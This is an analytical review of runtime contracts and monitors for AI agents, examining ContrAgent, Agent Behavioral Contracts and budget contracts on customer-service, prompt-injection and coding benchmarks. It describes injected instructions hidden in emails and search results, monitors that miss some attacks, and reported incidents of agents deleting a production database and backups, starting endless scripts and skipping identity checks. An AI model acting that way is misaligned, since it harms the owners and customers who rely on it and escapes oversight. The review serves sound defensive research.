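Hard evidence can also be incomplete. Ng and colleagues cite a finding that 7.8% of the fixes that passed the tests used for scoring on a well-known coding benchmark failed the developers' larger, full test suite. Their claim that a patch designed to steal data could not pass the gate is too strong, because a patch can do its intended job, pass every test and still steal data. Other safeguards would have to catch it. For work with no checkable standard, such as creative writing, Ng and colleagues would require human approval only for actions with consequences, such as sending the text to somebody.

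### ContrAgent's tests

Xiao and colleagues tested live enforcement on SOPBench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks in seven fields, including banking, healthcare and hotels. Some tasks are permitted under the written procedures and others are forbidden. "Success" is the share of permitted tasks that the agent completed, and "safety" is the share of forbidden tasks that it correctly did not carry out. The agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 40 tasks in each field:

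| Method | Success | Safety | Median extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 91% | 32% | – |
| Rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.91 seconds |
| A second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 seconds |
| Contracts | 90% | 98% | 0.14 seconds |

All three safeguards prevented most forbidden actions, but the prompt and the second model also prevented many permitted ones. Long procedures made this worse. Agents with the rules in their prompt completed 87% of permitted tasks that had one or two rules, but 18% of those that had ten or more. With contracts, success was at least 77% and safety at least 92% in every group of tasks.

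The difference was larger for a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Its safety was only 45% with the rules in its prompt, but 98% with contracts, because the monitor doesn't rely on the model's understanding of the rules. Its success with contracts fell to 68%, since a monitor can't make a weak model better at its tasks. In healthcare, the stronger Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 83% of permitted tasks with contracts and 90% without them, because after some blocks it didn't try again, even though it had received an explanation and the chance to do so.

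The conditions favoured the contracts because the researchers built them from the benchmark's own structured procedures, so the monitor had nearly the same rules as the scoring program. A company starting from a prose policy would first have to formalise it correctly. The high safety score may also depend on which tasks the agents attempted. The same contracts caught only about 75% of 5,435 recorded unsafe runs from 23 models. The researchers attribute the misses to rules that the contracts didn't cover.

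The second test used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in emails, calendar entries and search results. Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded runs by 22 models and checked whether ContrAgent would have blocked the harmful calls. A contract blocked any call with side effects if its target, such as an email address, came from a tool's output and the task did not legitimately require it. Across all models, the contracts reduced successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3% and wrongly blocked useful work in 0.8% of cases.

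Of the remaining attacks, 82% involved no harmful tool call, so a monitor of tool calls had nothing to block. Some of these distracted the agent from its task, and others got it to put the attacker's text in its reply. In the other 18%, the attacker steered the agent into a call whose arguments were all legitimate.

The result is less impressive than it looks, because the monitor used the benchmark's reference solutions to decide which targets were legitimate. A real email assistant has no reference solutions and would have to infer from the request who should receive a message. A replay also can't show what the agent would do after a block. It might finish the task safely or try the attack another way, but the result counts every blocked attack as stopped and every blocked task as failed.

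With GPT-4o under AgentDojo's main attack, ContrAgent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 47.7% to 11.1%, and the agent completed 71.8% of ordinary tasks. With a filter that uses a language model to remove unnecessary tools, only 6.8% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed the same share of tasks. But the filter adds about half a second per call, while ContrAgent adds less than a millisecond. A version of ContrAgent with contracts learned from the recorded attacks did better than both, but it was tested on the attacks it had learned from.

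ContrAgent also graded the 571 records of safe and unsafe agent behaviour in R-Judge. It caught 87% of the unsafe records, and 97% of the records it flagged were unsafe. Its combined score (F1) was 91.8%, compared with 74.4% for GPT-4o and about 89% for people. AgentAuditor, which uses a language model with a memory of earlier cases, did better than ContrAgent. In most of the unsafe records that ContrAgent missed, whether the behaviour was safe depended on the meaning of a message, which tests on tool calls can't check.

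Two of the paper's three authors work at Sponsio Labs, and ContrAgent began as a version of that company's open-source monitor. The models in these tests were old by late 2026, and newer ones may follow a written procedure much better without help. That would reduce the benefit of a monitor, but a check that doesn't depend on the model would still be as valuable.

### Successful runs that break a rule

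The most puzzling result comes from τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks for a retailer, an airline and a telecoms company. The benchmark normally scores only the outcome, by checking whether the database is in the right state at the end. Xiao and colleagues also checked the traces against 37 rules from the companies' written policies. They counted a task as reliably completed only if the agent got it right in all four attempts. For Claude 3.7, the results were:

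| Company | Right outcome every time | Right outcome and no violation | The same, ignoring one rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 59.6% | 0% | 59% |
| Airline | 36.0% | 0% | 26% |
| Telecoms | 25.4% | 0% | 19% |

Claude 3.7 did not complete any task reliably without breaking a rule. This was mostly due to one rule, found in all three policies, that forbids an agent to write to the customer and call a tool in the same turn. The model broke it in 97% to 99% of its successful runs. When that rule is excluded, Claude 3.7's retail score is almost the same as its score for outcomes alone.

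Most of those runs would not be failures under Avižienis and colleagues' definition. A customer gets the same service whether or not the agent writes "Let me look that up" while it looks up an order. The rule could still matter in some systems. For example, if a harness discarded any text that came with a tool call, the customer might never see an important question.

Other violations are serious even when the outcome is right. An agent that changes an order without checking the customer's identity will leave the database in the correct state if the customer is honest. A test of outcomes can't distinguish that run from a careful one, but the company could reasonably call it a failure because only luck prevented harm. For some violations, it is less clear how serious they are. In 46% of its successful telecoms runs, o4-mini took an action before looking up how much data the customer had used.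 Skipping ahead like this might lead to a wrong diagnosis, or the customer's problem might not have required the lookup.

One way to decide is to ask whether the company would want a monitor to block the action even if it knew the run would end well. It would surely want to block a change made without an identity check, but probably not a polite sentence during a lookup. A score that requires zero violations fails the run in both cases.

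Dropping a single rule can change which model scores higher. For the retailer, GPT-4.1 scored 46.5% with all 37 rules and Claude 3.7 scored zero. Without the rule on mixing text and tool calls, Claude 3.7 scored 59%. GPT-4.1 could not have matched that under any set of rules, because it got the right outcome every time on only 52.6% of tasks.

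## Contracts that allow for chance, recovery and chains of agents

Agent Behavioral Contracts, a framework Bhardwaj published in February 2026, distinguishes rules that must hold throughout a run from rules that may lapse for a few steps. Because a model can behave differently on each run, the contract also specifies how often the agent has to succeed.

### The parts of the contract

The contract is a list of six parts,

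C = (P, I_hard, I_soft, G_hard, G_soft, R).

An invariant tests the state of the run, and a governance rule tests an action. For the shop's refund agent, the parts could be:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| P: preconditions | The customer has logged in |
| I_hard: hard invariants | No message contains a card number |
| I_soft: soft invariants | The tone stays polite |
| G_hard: hard governance rules | No refund exceeds $42 |
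| G_soft: soft governance rules | Each reply takes less than ten seconds |
| R: recovery | If the tone slips, ask the model to rewrite its reply |

A company writes the contract in a structured text file, and a library called AgentAssert enforces it while the agent runs. Each check compares a named field, such as a tone score, with a value. A separate program has to calculate the tone score, and if it scores sarcasm as polite, the check will use that wrong score.

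Recovery applies only to the soft rules. By default the library just reports a soft violation, and the company has to supply the repair. *Agent Contracts* (2026) describes a different framework, also called Agent Contracts, that limits what agents may spend and pass on to others.

### What (p, δ, k)-satisfaction requires

Let H(t) be the share of hard rules that hold at step t, and S(t) the share of soft rules. An agent (p, δ, k)-satisfies its contract over a session of T steps if both of these are true whenever the preconditions hold at the start:

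Pr[ H(t) = 1 for every t from 0 to T ] ≥ p

Pr[ for every t with S(t) < 1 − δ, some t′ from t to min(t + k, T) has S(t′) ≥ 1 − δ ] ≥ p

The first line means that the agent breaks no hard rule during the whole session, with probability at least p. The second means that whenever soft compliance falls below 1 − δ, it returns to that level within k steps, again with probability at least p.

For a financial adviser, Bhardwaj suggests p = 0.99, δ = 0.10 and k = 3. On average, the contract then allows a broken hard rule in at most 10 sessions per 1,000, and a soft lapse that lasts too long in at most 10. These may be different sessions, so up to 20 could fail.

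The deadline of k steps makes the soft condition a safety property in Alpern and Schneider's sense, so a monitor can report a breach as soon as the deadline passes. But the definition allows some behaviour that a company would probably not want:

- With ten soft rules and δ = 0.10, an agent may break the same rule at every step, because the other nine keep S(t) at 0.90.
- With five soft rules, an agent may be rude in every second message, because each polite message counts as a recovery.
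- A lapse in the final message always breaks the soft condition if it takes S(t) below 1 − δ, because no steps remain in which to recover.

A company could close the first two gaps by giving important soft rules their own deadlines and limiting how often each may lapse.

### How much recovery helps

Suppose an agent complies with its soft rules at each step with probability 0.99, independently of the other steps. The probability that it complies for 100 steps in a row is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.366.

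Now suppose that a repair succeeds within the allowed window for r = 95% of violations. An unrepaired violation then occurs at any given step with probability

(1 − q)(1 − r) = 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005.

The probability of at least one such event can't exceed the sum of the probabilities for the individual steps. Over T steps, the chance that the agent recovers from everything is therefore at least 1 − 0.0005T, which is 0.95 for 100 steps. Bhardwaj concludes that recovery turns exponential decay into linear decay.

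The arithmetic is right, but it is the bound that falls in a straight line. Under the same assumption of independent steps, the exact probability is (1 − 0.0005)ᵀ, which still decays exponentially, only more slowly:

| Steps | No recovery | With recovery, exact | With recovery, stated bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.366 | 0.951 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.606 | 0.50 |
| 2,000 | Almost 0 | 0.368 | 0 |
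| 10,000 | Almost 0 | 0.007 | Below 0, so it guarantees nothing |

With recovery, the agent can run for 2,000 steps at roughly the same risk as 100 steps without it. But an agent that runs for weeks will still fail eventually.

The benefit depends heavily on r. Bhardwaj measured a recovery rate of 17% for one model, Mistral Large 3, in long sessions. With r = 0.17 and the other numbers unchanged, the exact probability for 100 steps is 0.43, not much better than 0.366. Repair failures may also be correlated. Granite's 19 attempts to fix a missing brace all failed for the same reason, so the twentieth was unlikely to have an independent chance of success.

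This kind of recovery doesn't help with hard rules. If an agent has sent a customer's card number to a stranger, a corrected message does not bring it back. An agent that keeps its hard rules with probability 0.99 per step has only a 0.366 chance of getting through 100 steps without breaking one. To raise that chance to 0.99, it could break a hard rule at most about once in 10,000 steps. Checking each action before it happens is a more realistic way to reach that rate than relying on the agent alone. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes AgentBound, which enforces an owner's signed rules deterministically when the agent acts.

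An author should use the same reasoning to decide which rules to call soft. Tone can be a soft rule if the harness holds each reply until it passes the check. If the reply has already gone out, a rewrite can only limit the damage.

### A model of drift

An agent may also move away from its intended behaviour gradually, for example by becoming more casual as a conversation goes on. Bhardwaj measures this with a drift score between 0 and 1:

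D = w_c × (1 − C) + w_d × JSD(P_observed, P_reference).

C is the weighted share of rules that the agent is keeping. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, compares the agent's recent mix of actions with its mix in a well-behaved reference session. It is 0 if the two mixes are identical and 1 if they share no actions. The second term is meant to give early warning, because an agent may start using different tools before it breaks a rule. The default weights are 0.6 for w_c and 0.4 for w_d.

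The second term reacts weakly to moderate changes. If an agent that normally splits its actions equally between looking things up and writing messages moves to an 80–20 split, the divergence is about 0.07, which adds only 0.03 to the drift score.

Bhardwaj then assumes that drift follows the equation

dD = (α − γD)dt + σdW.

In a short time dt, drift D rises by a constant amount set by α, and enforcement reduces it in proportion to its current size, at a rate set by γ. The last term adds random fluctuations of size σ. The first two effects cancel when D = α/γ, so drift settles around that value. If α is 0.02 per turn and γ is 0.2, the long-run mean is 0.10. Starting from zero, drift covers on average 63% of the distance to that mean in five turns and 91% in 12.

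The mathematics is standard, since this is the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, which physicists use for a particle that random knocks push about while a force pulls it back. It does not establish that agents behave like this, and there are several reasons for doubt:

- The random knocks in the equation are independent, but an agent's steps are connected. A mistake stays in the prompt and can cause others.
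- The score can't leave the range from 0 to 1, but the process can take any value. With no enforcement (γ = 0), the equation makes average drift grow for ever, which is impossible for a capped score.
- Bhardwaj offers γ > α as a design rule, because it keeps mean drift below 1. A score capped at 1 has a mean of at most 1 anyway, so this rule promises almost nothing. The useful question is whether α/γ is small.

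The paper's data also fit the equation poorly. In sessions of 12 turns, GPT-5.2's drift stayed near 0.083 for eight turns and then climbed to 0.169 by the last. Drift in the other three models in this test also held steady and then rose. Under the equation, drift that starts below its long-run mean should rise fastest at first and then level off. Drift was still increasing when the sessions ended, so they don't show where it would have stopped. Bhardwaj interprets the same curves as confirmation because they stayed below an alert threshold and the fitted equation explained 49% to 75% of the variation.

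A better test is to remove recovery, which in the theory is what supplies γ. Drift should then rise. In Bhardwaj's experiment it did not change at all:

| Model | Mean drift, full contract | Mean drift, no recovery | Mean drift, no rules at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.084 | 0.084 | 0.084 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.121 | 0.121 | 0.121 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.153 | 0.153 | 0.153 |

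The paper describes these as separate sessions, but models that vary from run to run would be unlikely to match to three decimal places, and an agent with no rules should have no compliance component in its score. Whatever explains the match, the table does not support the claim that recovery limits drift. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) state in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, a sequel published in August, that they have not estimated α, γ or σ from data and that the library does not implement the drift equation.

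### What the experiments measured

Bhardwaj reports two kinds of test. The first, AgentContract-Bench, consists of 200 made-up traces of five to eight steps, with the violations already marked. The library found every marked violation. As Bhardwaj acknowledges, this shows that the library applies its own rules correctly, but not that it can spot bad behaviour in real text, because the traces already contain fields such as "personal data detected: true".

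The other test used 1,980 live sessions. The models played a financial adviser in ten kinds of conversation, under a contract with 12 rules that GPT-4o-mini judged after every turn. Seven models took part in the main experiment, with 30 six-turn sessions under the contract and 30 without it:

| Model | Hard compliance, contract | Hard compliance, no contract | Soft violations per session, contract | Soft violations per session, no contract |
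|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 6.07 | 0.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.6% | 91.4% | 6.50 | 0.30 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.5% | 99.3% | 6.10 | 0.03 |
| Grok-4 Fast | 98.9% | 98.6% | 6.77 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 99.7% | 5.23 | 0.00 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 88.2% | 83.8% | 6.83 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 5.57 | 0.00 |

The reported 88% to 100% hard compliance is an average share of rules kept, which is much easier to achieve than the first condition of (p, δ, k)-satisfaction, which fails if a session contains even one hard violation. Mistral Large 3 averaged 4.23 per session. The contract made no significant difference to hard compliance for five of the seven models. For the other two, the difference may have arisen just because the models could read the rules. Only the agents under contract had the rules in their prompts, and the library recorded hard violations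 without trying to correct them.

The main claim is that agents under contract "detect" five to seven soft violations per session that agents without a contract miss. Bhardwaj calls this the transparency effect and compares it to a test suite that reveals bugs already in a program. The comparison would fit if the agents without a contract had broken just as many rules and nobody had checked. But Bhardwaj also reports that the baseline figures come from running those agents' sessions through the same evaluator afterwards. In that case, they broke fewer soft rules than the agents under contract.

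The figures suggest that the two groups were not evaluated in the same way. Llama 3.3 70B's baseline shows no soft violations but a soft compliance of 98.7%, which can't both be right if they come from the same checks. In the sequel, Bhardwaj and colleagues say that the baseline finds almost no soft violations "by construction", because an agent without a monitor can't report any. If so, the contrast results from the design of the experiment and is not evidence of how either group behaved.

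The violations under contract are also suspiciously regular. For GPT-5.2, the published mean and effect size are exactly what would result if 28 of the 30 sessions had six soft violations and the other two had seven. That is about one violation per turn, which looks more like a single rule that almost no reply could satisfy than separate mistakes. Bhardwaj and colleagues describe a fault in an earlier version of the library that made a rule evaluate as false during measurement when it held during enforcement, but they don't say whether it affected these sessions.

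In the 12-turn sessions, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 recovered every time, Llama 3.3 70B half the time and Mistral Large 3 17% of the time. Despite its perfect recovery rate, GPT-5.2 averaged 15.7 soft violations per session, so it kept needing repairs. In the test that removed recovery, GPT-5.2's soft compliance stayed at 83.1%. The paper's overall reliability index fell by about 0.2, but that index includes a term for recovery itself.

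Another 720 sessions stress-tested the agent at the third turn with injected instructions, contradictory advice or requests at the edge of what the rules allowed. GPT-5.2 followed all its hard rules. Contradictory advice reduced Llama 3.3 70B's compliance with hard rules from 100% to 93.3%, while direct injection made some models more cautious and reduced their violations of soft rules.

One incidental finding may be the most useful to companies. The default filter for harmful content on Microsoft's Azure platform blocked 40% to 60% of legitimate sessions because the contract's text contained words such as "prohibited" and "violated". Bhardwaj had to use a less strict filter and soften the contract's wording.

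The method was hard for outsiders to check at first because Bhardwaj, a senior manager at the consultancy Accenture with a patent pending on it, withheld algorithms and settings. The paper also describes a comparison of the judge model with human labels, but the results are missing from the discussion section, where they were due. The sequel reports that the patent claim has been withdrawn, and anyone can now install AgentAssert and read its code. The library's page still advertises "mathematical guarantees" and lists the drift equation among its main features.

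### Four conditions for a chain

Companies often connect agents in a chain, where each works on the previous one's output. Bhardwaj gives four conditions under which two agents that keep their own contracts also keep a combined contract. In the paper's example, an intake agent collects a loan application, an analysis agent assesses the risk, and a decision agent approves or refuses the loan.

| Condition | What it requires | How the loan chain could break it |
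|---|---|---|
| Compatible interfaces | The first agent's output has the form the second expects | The intake agent leaves out required fields |
| Discharged assumptions | The first agent's guarantees, with any rule on the hand-off, imply the second's preconditions | The analysis agent needs a credit score that nobody retrieved |
| Consistent governance | The second agent's rules forbid nothing that the first agent's rules allow | The decision agent looks at demographic data that the chain's rules forbid |
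| Independent recovery | The first agent's repairs leave the second agent's preconditions true | A repair asks for the applicant's data again, and the new data no longer fit the decision agent's rules |

The first two are familiar from Meyer's contracts and would catch cases such as the flight booking with no departure airport. The fourth is a sensible addition, because a repair that works for one agent can easily cause problems for the next.

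The third condition is too strict as Bhardwaj defines it. Suppose a payment agent that may issue refunds passes its results to a reporting agent that may not. The condition fails because the second agent's rules forbid something the first's allow, yet this arrangement is safer than letting both agents issue refunds. Reid and colleagues recommend reducing authority in this way at each hand-off. The loan example avoids this problem by comparing an agent's actions with a policy for the whole chain, which seems a better rule.

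The library does not check these conditions. Whoever connects two contracts has to establish that they hold.

### Multiplying reliabilities

Agents that keep their contracts only most of the time need a fifth condition, independence. Once the second agent has received a proper hand-off, its chance of success must not depend on what happened inside the first. The chain's reliability is then at least

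p_chain ≥ p_A × p_B × p_h,

where p_h is the probability that the hand-off works. Longer chains multiply in the same way. If every agent keeps its contract 95% of the time:

| Agents | Perfect hand-offs | Hand-offs that work 98% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.857 | 0.823 |
| 5 | 0.774 | 0.714 |
| 10 | 0.599 | 0.499 |

For a chain of ten to succeed 95% of the time with perfect hand-offs, each agent would need a reliability of about 99.5%.

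If the agents' failures are not independent, the chain's success rate can be anywhere from 50%, when no two of the ten agents ever fail on the same case, to 95%, when they all fail on the same cases. For a simple chain, shared weaknesses usually make the true rate higher than the product of the individual rates, because the chain fails if any agent fails and overlapping failures affect fewer cases. Bhardwaj warned instead that the product would be too optimistic when agents share a model.

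In their sequel, Bhardwaj and colleagues measured this with pairs of agents on retail and financial tasks, which ordinary code scored. In one arrangement, both agents ran on Mistral Small, a model with 24 billion parameters, and the first handed its work to the second. Over 6,000 tasks, the results were:

| | Second agent succeeds | Second agent fails |
|---|---|---|
| First agent succeeds | 3,582 | 52 |
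| First agent fails | 189 | 2,177 |

The first agent succeeded on 60.6% of tasks and the second on 62.9%. Both succeeded on 59.7% of tasks, well above the 38.1% obtained by multiplying the two rates. The calculation should use the second agent's success rate on tasks where the first succeeded, which was 98.6%, instead of its overall rate. When the first agent failed, the second succeeded only 8.0% of the time.

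Part of this must come from bad input, because a faulty hand-off makes the second agent's task harder. When the first agent ran on Grok 4.5, a much stronger model, the second agent's failure rate fell from 37.2% to 5.9%, although the second agent still ran on Mistral Small. An agent's reliability therefore depends on its input. An agent that is 95% reliable in tests with clean input may be far less reliable when it receives another agent's mistakes, and multiplying such figures would then overstate the chain's reliability.

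Bhardwaj and colleagues also tested Mistral Small agents that worked on the same task without seeing each other's output. These agents still failed together on 83% to 85% of the tasks that at least one of them failed, so shared input does not fully explain why agents fail together. The common model and the difficulty of particular tasks could both contribute.

This matters most when one agent is supposed to catch another's mistakes. If the two agents in the table had failed independently, both would have failed on 14.6% of tasks. Instead, both failed on 36.3%. A company that assumed independence would have overestimated how much protection the second agent provided as a backup.

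Running the second agent on a different model reduced shared failures, but most remained. Of the tasks that at least one agent failed, both failed 90.0% when they ran on Mistral Small and 79.5% when the second ran on Google's Gemma 3. Whether the replacement model came from the same company or a different one made no consistent difference. The replacement models also differed in ability, so the experiment can't separate the effect of using a different model from that of using a better or worse one. Whether the strongest current models share failures to the same extent is untested.

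### How many runs a guarantee needs

The value of p in a contract is a target, and a company has to test whether its agent meets it. Bhardwaj claims that a sequential test needs about 150 to 300 sessions, compared with 18,445 for a standard method. A sequential test reassesses the evidence after every session and stops when the answer is clear enough.

Sequential tests are efficient, but this comparison exaggerates the saving. The 18,445 sessions would measure reliability to within one percentage point, while the sequential test only distinguishes 90% from 95%. To measure within five points, the standard method needs

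n = ln(2 / 0.05) / (2 × 0.05²) ≈ 738

sessions. The sequential test needs about 159 on average if the agent's true rate is 95%, so it is roughly five times as efficient, not 60 to 120 times.

Companies also tend to watch a running score and stop testing when it looks good, so a poor agent can pass by luck. Bhardwaj and colleagues limit this risk with a method based on betting. To test whether an agent succeeds more than 80% of the time, a company starts with an imaginary stake of 1, multiplies it by 1.125 after each success and halves it after each failure. The agent passes if the stake reaches 20, which takes 26 successes in a row or a longer run with some failures. If the true success rate is exactly 80%, the stake stays the same on average, because 0.8 × 1.125 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however long the company watches. In simulations of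 agents at exactly 80%, this rule wrongly passed 4.7%.

The most direct way to test a chain of agents is to run the whole chain and count how often every agent succeeds. Bhardwaj and colleagues had four agents work on 717 tasks, and all four succeeded on 53.3% of them, which gives a lower bound of about 50% with 95% confidence. A company that has tested only parts of a chain can calculate the lowest overall success rate consistent with those tests. Here, the success rates of each agent and each pair gave a lower bound of 24.6%, and adding the rates for every group of three raised it to 41.2%. Both calculations assume that the tasks are independent of one another, but not that the agents are.

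Such a result covers only the tasks, model versions and arrangement of agents in the test, and it does not expire. In one check of the betting method, an agent was certified and then failed 340 times in a row, and the software still listed it as certified. The certificate was still correct about the earlier evidence, but a company would need a separate rule for withdrawing it, and a new test whenever the company changed a model.

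## Which clauses could bind every kind of agent

Calling a clause universal can mean that it still works after any one of four changes: a new model with the same tools, a new harness, a different kind of work, or a different agent design, such as a group of agents or an agent that clicks on web pages instead of calling tools. Researchers have tested changes of model fairly well and the other changes hardly at all.

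### How far contracts have carried over

Xiao and colleagues used the same ContrAgent contracts for Gemini 2.5 Flash and the weaker Flash-Lite, and safety was 98% with both. They also replayed recorded runs from 23 models against the same contracts. For 19 models, the contracts raised false alarms on fewer than 1% of safe runs. The highest false-alarm rate was 4.5%, for Llama 3.1 8B.

The contracts were less consistent at catching violations. Among models with at least 100 unsafe runs, the share of those runs caught ranged from 64% for GPT-4.1 to 81% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The share was 55% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored 98% in the live test. Xiao and colleagues don't explain that gap, but the recorded runs may contain subtler violations than the live test. Because models break different rules, a library of contracts can avoid flagging safe runs from any model and still miss more of one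 model's unsafe runs than another's.

**Harnesses.** Xiao and colleagues state that their contracts apply to any agent with the same tool interface. No published test seems to run one set of contracts on two harnesses and compare the verdicts. The verdicts could easily differ, because the monitor receives only what the harness reports. Suppose a contract allows one refund per customer, and a harness retries any request that times out without reporting the retry. The trace shows one refund call, but the payment service may have received two. If the harness left retries to the agent, the second call would appear in the trace and the monitor would detect the violation.

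ContrAgent worked in all seven fields of the customer-service test, with 100% safety in six and 83% in the university tasks. But each field's contracts were built from that field's own procedures, so the result supports the method without showing that any clause would work in another field. Most of a bank's contracts wouldn't apply in a hotel, and nobody seems to have tested one field's library, unchanged, in another.

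Budgets are the only clause with direct evidence across agent architectures, which comes from tests on single agents and small groups. For the other clauses, there seems to be no published comparison between an agent that calls named tools and one that clicks on a screen. Xiao and colleagues leave contracts for groups of agents to future work.

### Five clauses and their bindings

A binding states which concrete tools, arguments and data a general rule refers to in a given system. The table shows how a company might bind five plausible clauses for three kinds of agent:

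| General rule | Coding agent | Customer-service agent | Browser agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay within a budget | Tokens, test runs, server time | Tokens, messages, refunds per customer | Tokens, pages, money spent at checkouts |
| Get authority before an irreversible act | The project's owner approves deleting data or publishing code | The customer approves account changes, and a supervisor approves large refunds | The user approves purchases, submissions and deletions |
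| Treat retrieved text as data, not orders | Bug reports and tool output can't authorise a command | Order notes and attachments can't authorise a refund | Web pages can't authorise a purchase or a message |
| Report truthfully what was done | "Tests passed" requires the output of those tests on the final code | "Refunded" requires a receipt from the payment service | "Ordered" requires an order number from the shop |
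| Stop when told | Start no new commands and end background processes | Start no new account changes | Click and type nothing more |

All of these look reasonable, but each clause has cases where its binding fails.

### Counting what an agent spends

The best candidate for a universal clause comes from *Agent Contracts*, which Qing Ye and Jing Tan published in January 2026. Their contract sets a budget for each resource an agent can use up, such as tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), searches, seconds or dollars. If cᵢ(t) is the amount of resource i that the agent has used by time t, and bᵢ is the budget, the agent must keep

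cᵢ(t) ≤ bᵢ for every resource i.

Running over on any one resource ends the run, so an agent can't make up for extra searches by saving tokens.

An agent that delegates work has to divide its own budget. Suppose a coordinator has 100,000 tokens. It keeps 10% in reserve and divides the rest in proportion to how hard it expects each job to be, giving 40,000 tokens to a researcher, 30,000 to an analyst and 20,000 to a writer. Each can delegate further within its share, and unspent tokens return to a common pool. The budgets an agent hands out can never add up to more than its own, and a program can check this without any information about the work.

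Ye and Tan tested the rule with three agents on 50 research topics and found no violations. However, the rule they checked limits what agents receive, which is weaker than limiting what they use. One agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the monitor stopped it. If that happened to the researcher in the example and the others used their full shares, the total would reach 106,000. The monitor can count a model call's tokens only after the call returns, so it can block the next call but can't interrupt the current one. In practice, an agent can use up to its budget plus the tokens from one call. Capping the length of each reply reduces the possible overrun.

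Their most striking result comes from a pair of agents that wrote and reviewed code for 70 programming problems, once with a contract and once without:

| | No contract | Contract |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum rounds of revision | 6 | 3 |
| Token limit | None | 50,000 |
| Average rounds used | 3.00 | 1.71 |
| Average tokens used | 34,606 | 3,461 |
| Problems solved | 60.0% | 52.9% |

The contract cut token use by 90%, but the token limit can't have been responsible. Given the average and variance that Ye and Tan report, no run under contract can have used more than about 30,000 tokens. The saving must have come instead from allowing fewer rounds and model calls and from telling the agents how much of their budget was left. Without a contract, the standard deviation was about 73,000 tokens, twice the average, so much of the difference must come from a few enormous runs of the kind a budget is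 supposed to stop.

The agents solved five fewer problems under contract. The difference could be chance (p = 0.13), but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real decline in performance. In another of Ye and Tan's experiments, a model solved 70% of logic puzzles under the tightest settings and 86% under the loosest.

A reported $47,000 loop motivates their paper. Two of the four agents in a market-research system kept asking each other for help and clarification, and nobody noticed for 11 days. The story comes from GetOnStack, a company that was developing a product to prevent such accidents, and ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) warns that the account is partly promotional. The reported weekly costs of $127, $891, $6,240 and $18,400 add up to only $25,658, so the headline figure is doubtful. Whichever figure is right, a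 cap of $500 a week would have stopped the system in its second week, without anybody having to understand what the agents were discussing.

### Why counting transfers better than judging

A monitor can check whether an agent has exceeded a numerical limit using only the limit and a record of each event. All eight agent frameworks that Ye and Tan compared already have built-in limits on rounds and running time. Judging whether a deletion is wise or a reply is misleading also requires knowing what the action means in its setting, and that meaning varies from one agent to the next.

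ContrAgent's results fit this explanation. Checks on values and thresholds accounted for 74% to 100% of the violations it caught, depending on the model. Xiao and colleagues also calculated that detection would rise only from 75.1% to 75.4% if the most influential test in their contracts, whether the main action had succeeded, were always right. In a system with structured tool calls, a program can evaluate such tests almost perfectly.

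Even a budget requires some local decisions about what to count. Models divide text into tokens differently and have different prices, so a limit in dollars carries over better than one in tokens. A budget also covers only what the harness measures. In Shapira and colleagues' study, the agent Ash started two scripts that would run forever. Such scripts use no tokens, so a token budget would not have stopped them. When a browser agent buys something, the amount spent may appear only as a price on a web page.

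A budget limits harm only when harm grows with the resources an agent uses, whereas the agent that deleted PocketOS's database needed only one call. Budgets can also cause failures. An agent that runs out of tokens after issuing a refund but before recording it leaves the shop's accounts wrong, even though it kept to its budget.

### Authority before an irreversible act

To enforce this clause, a monitor has to recognise which acts are irreversible. The call that deleted PocketOS's data was named "volumeDelete", according to Particle.news' *AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. The name shows that the call deletes something, but not that it deletes the backups too. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that this depended on how Railway, the hosting service, stored the backups.

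Particle.news adds that Railway later reported recovering the data and introducing a delay for deletions. If an owner can cancel during the delay, a call that was irreversible in April is now reversible under the same name. A contract that lists irreversible calls can therefore become wrong without any change to the agent or its tools.

A list of call names can also flag harmless actions, such as deleting a temporary file, and miss harmful ones, such as a call named "sync" that may overwrite the only copy of something. Browser agents are harder still, because the harness may record only the screen position of a click, and the same click can open a menu on one page and buy a flight on another. The binding therefore has to depend on what the page shows, which the site's owner can change at any time.

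The clause also needs each deployment to define who can give approval. Ash asked for permission before resetting its email, but asked somebody who had no right to give it. Song proposes that an approval should cover one specific item and a stated scope. That would help, but people can still misunderstand what they are approving. The PocketOS agent was working on a problem in a test environment, and if it had asked to delete a test volume, an engineer might well have agreed.

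Song's rule for delegation needs less local detail. A helper may do only what its parent agent and the original caller are both allowed to do, and software outside the model works out these permissions at every hand-off. The rule resembles Ye and Tan's rule for budgets, except that permissions don't run out. A coordinator can give three helpers the same permission to read a file, but can't give each of them its whole budget.

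### Retrieved text as data

Coding agents regularly retrieve instructions that they should follow. A project's README may include a command for contributors to run before submitting a change, and a bug report may describe the change that the user wants. A binding for this clause could have the agent trust files that the project's maintainers control and distrust comments from strangers. But maintainers also accept changes from strangers, so a hostile instruction can end up in a trusted file.

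A customer's message can instruct the agent on some matters but only inform it on others. Customers can cancel their own orders, but claiming that a manager approved a $500 refund does not authorise one. Someone using a browser agent may even ask it to follow the instructions on a page. A better general rule would be that retrieved text can't extend what the user or owner has authorised. This rule covers all three cases, but applying it requires knowing what they authorised.

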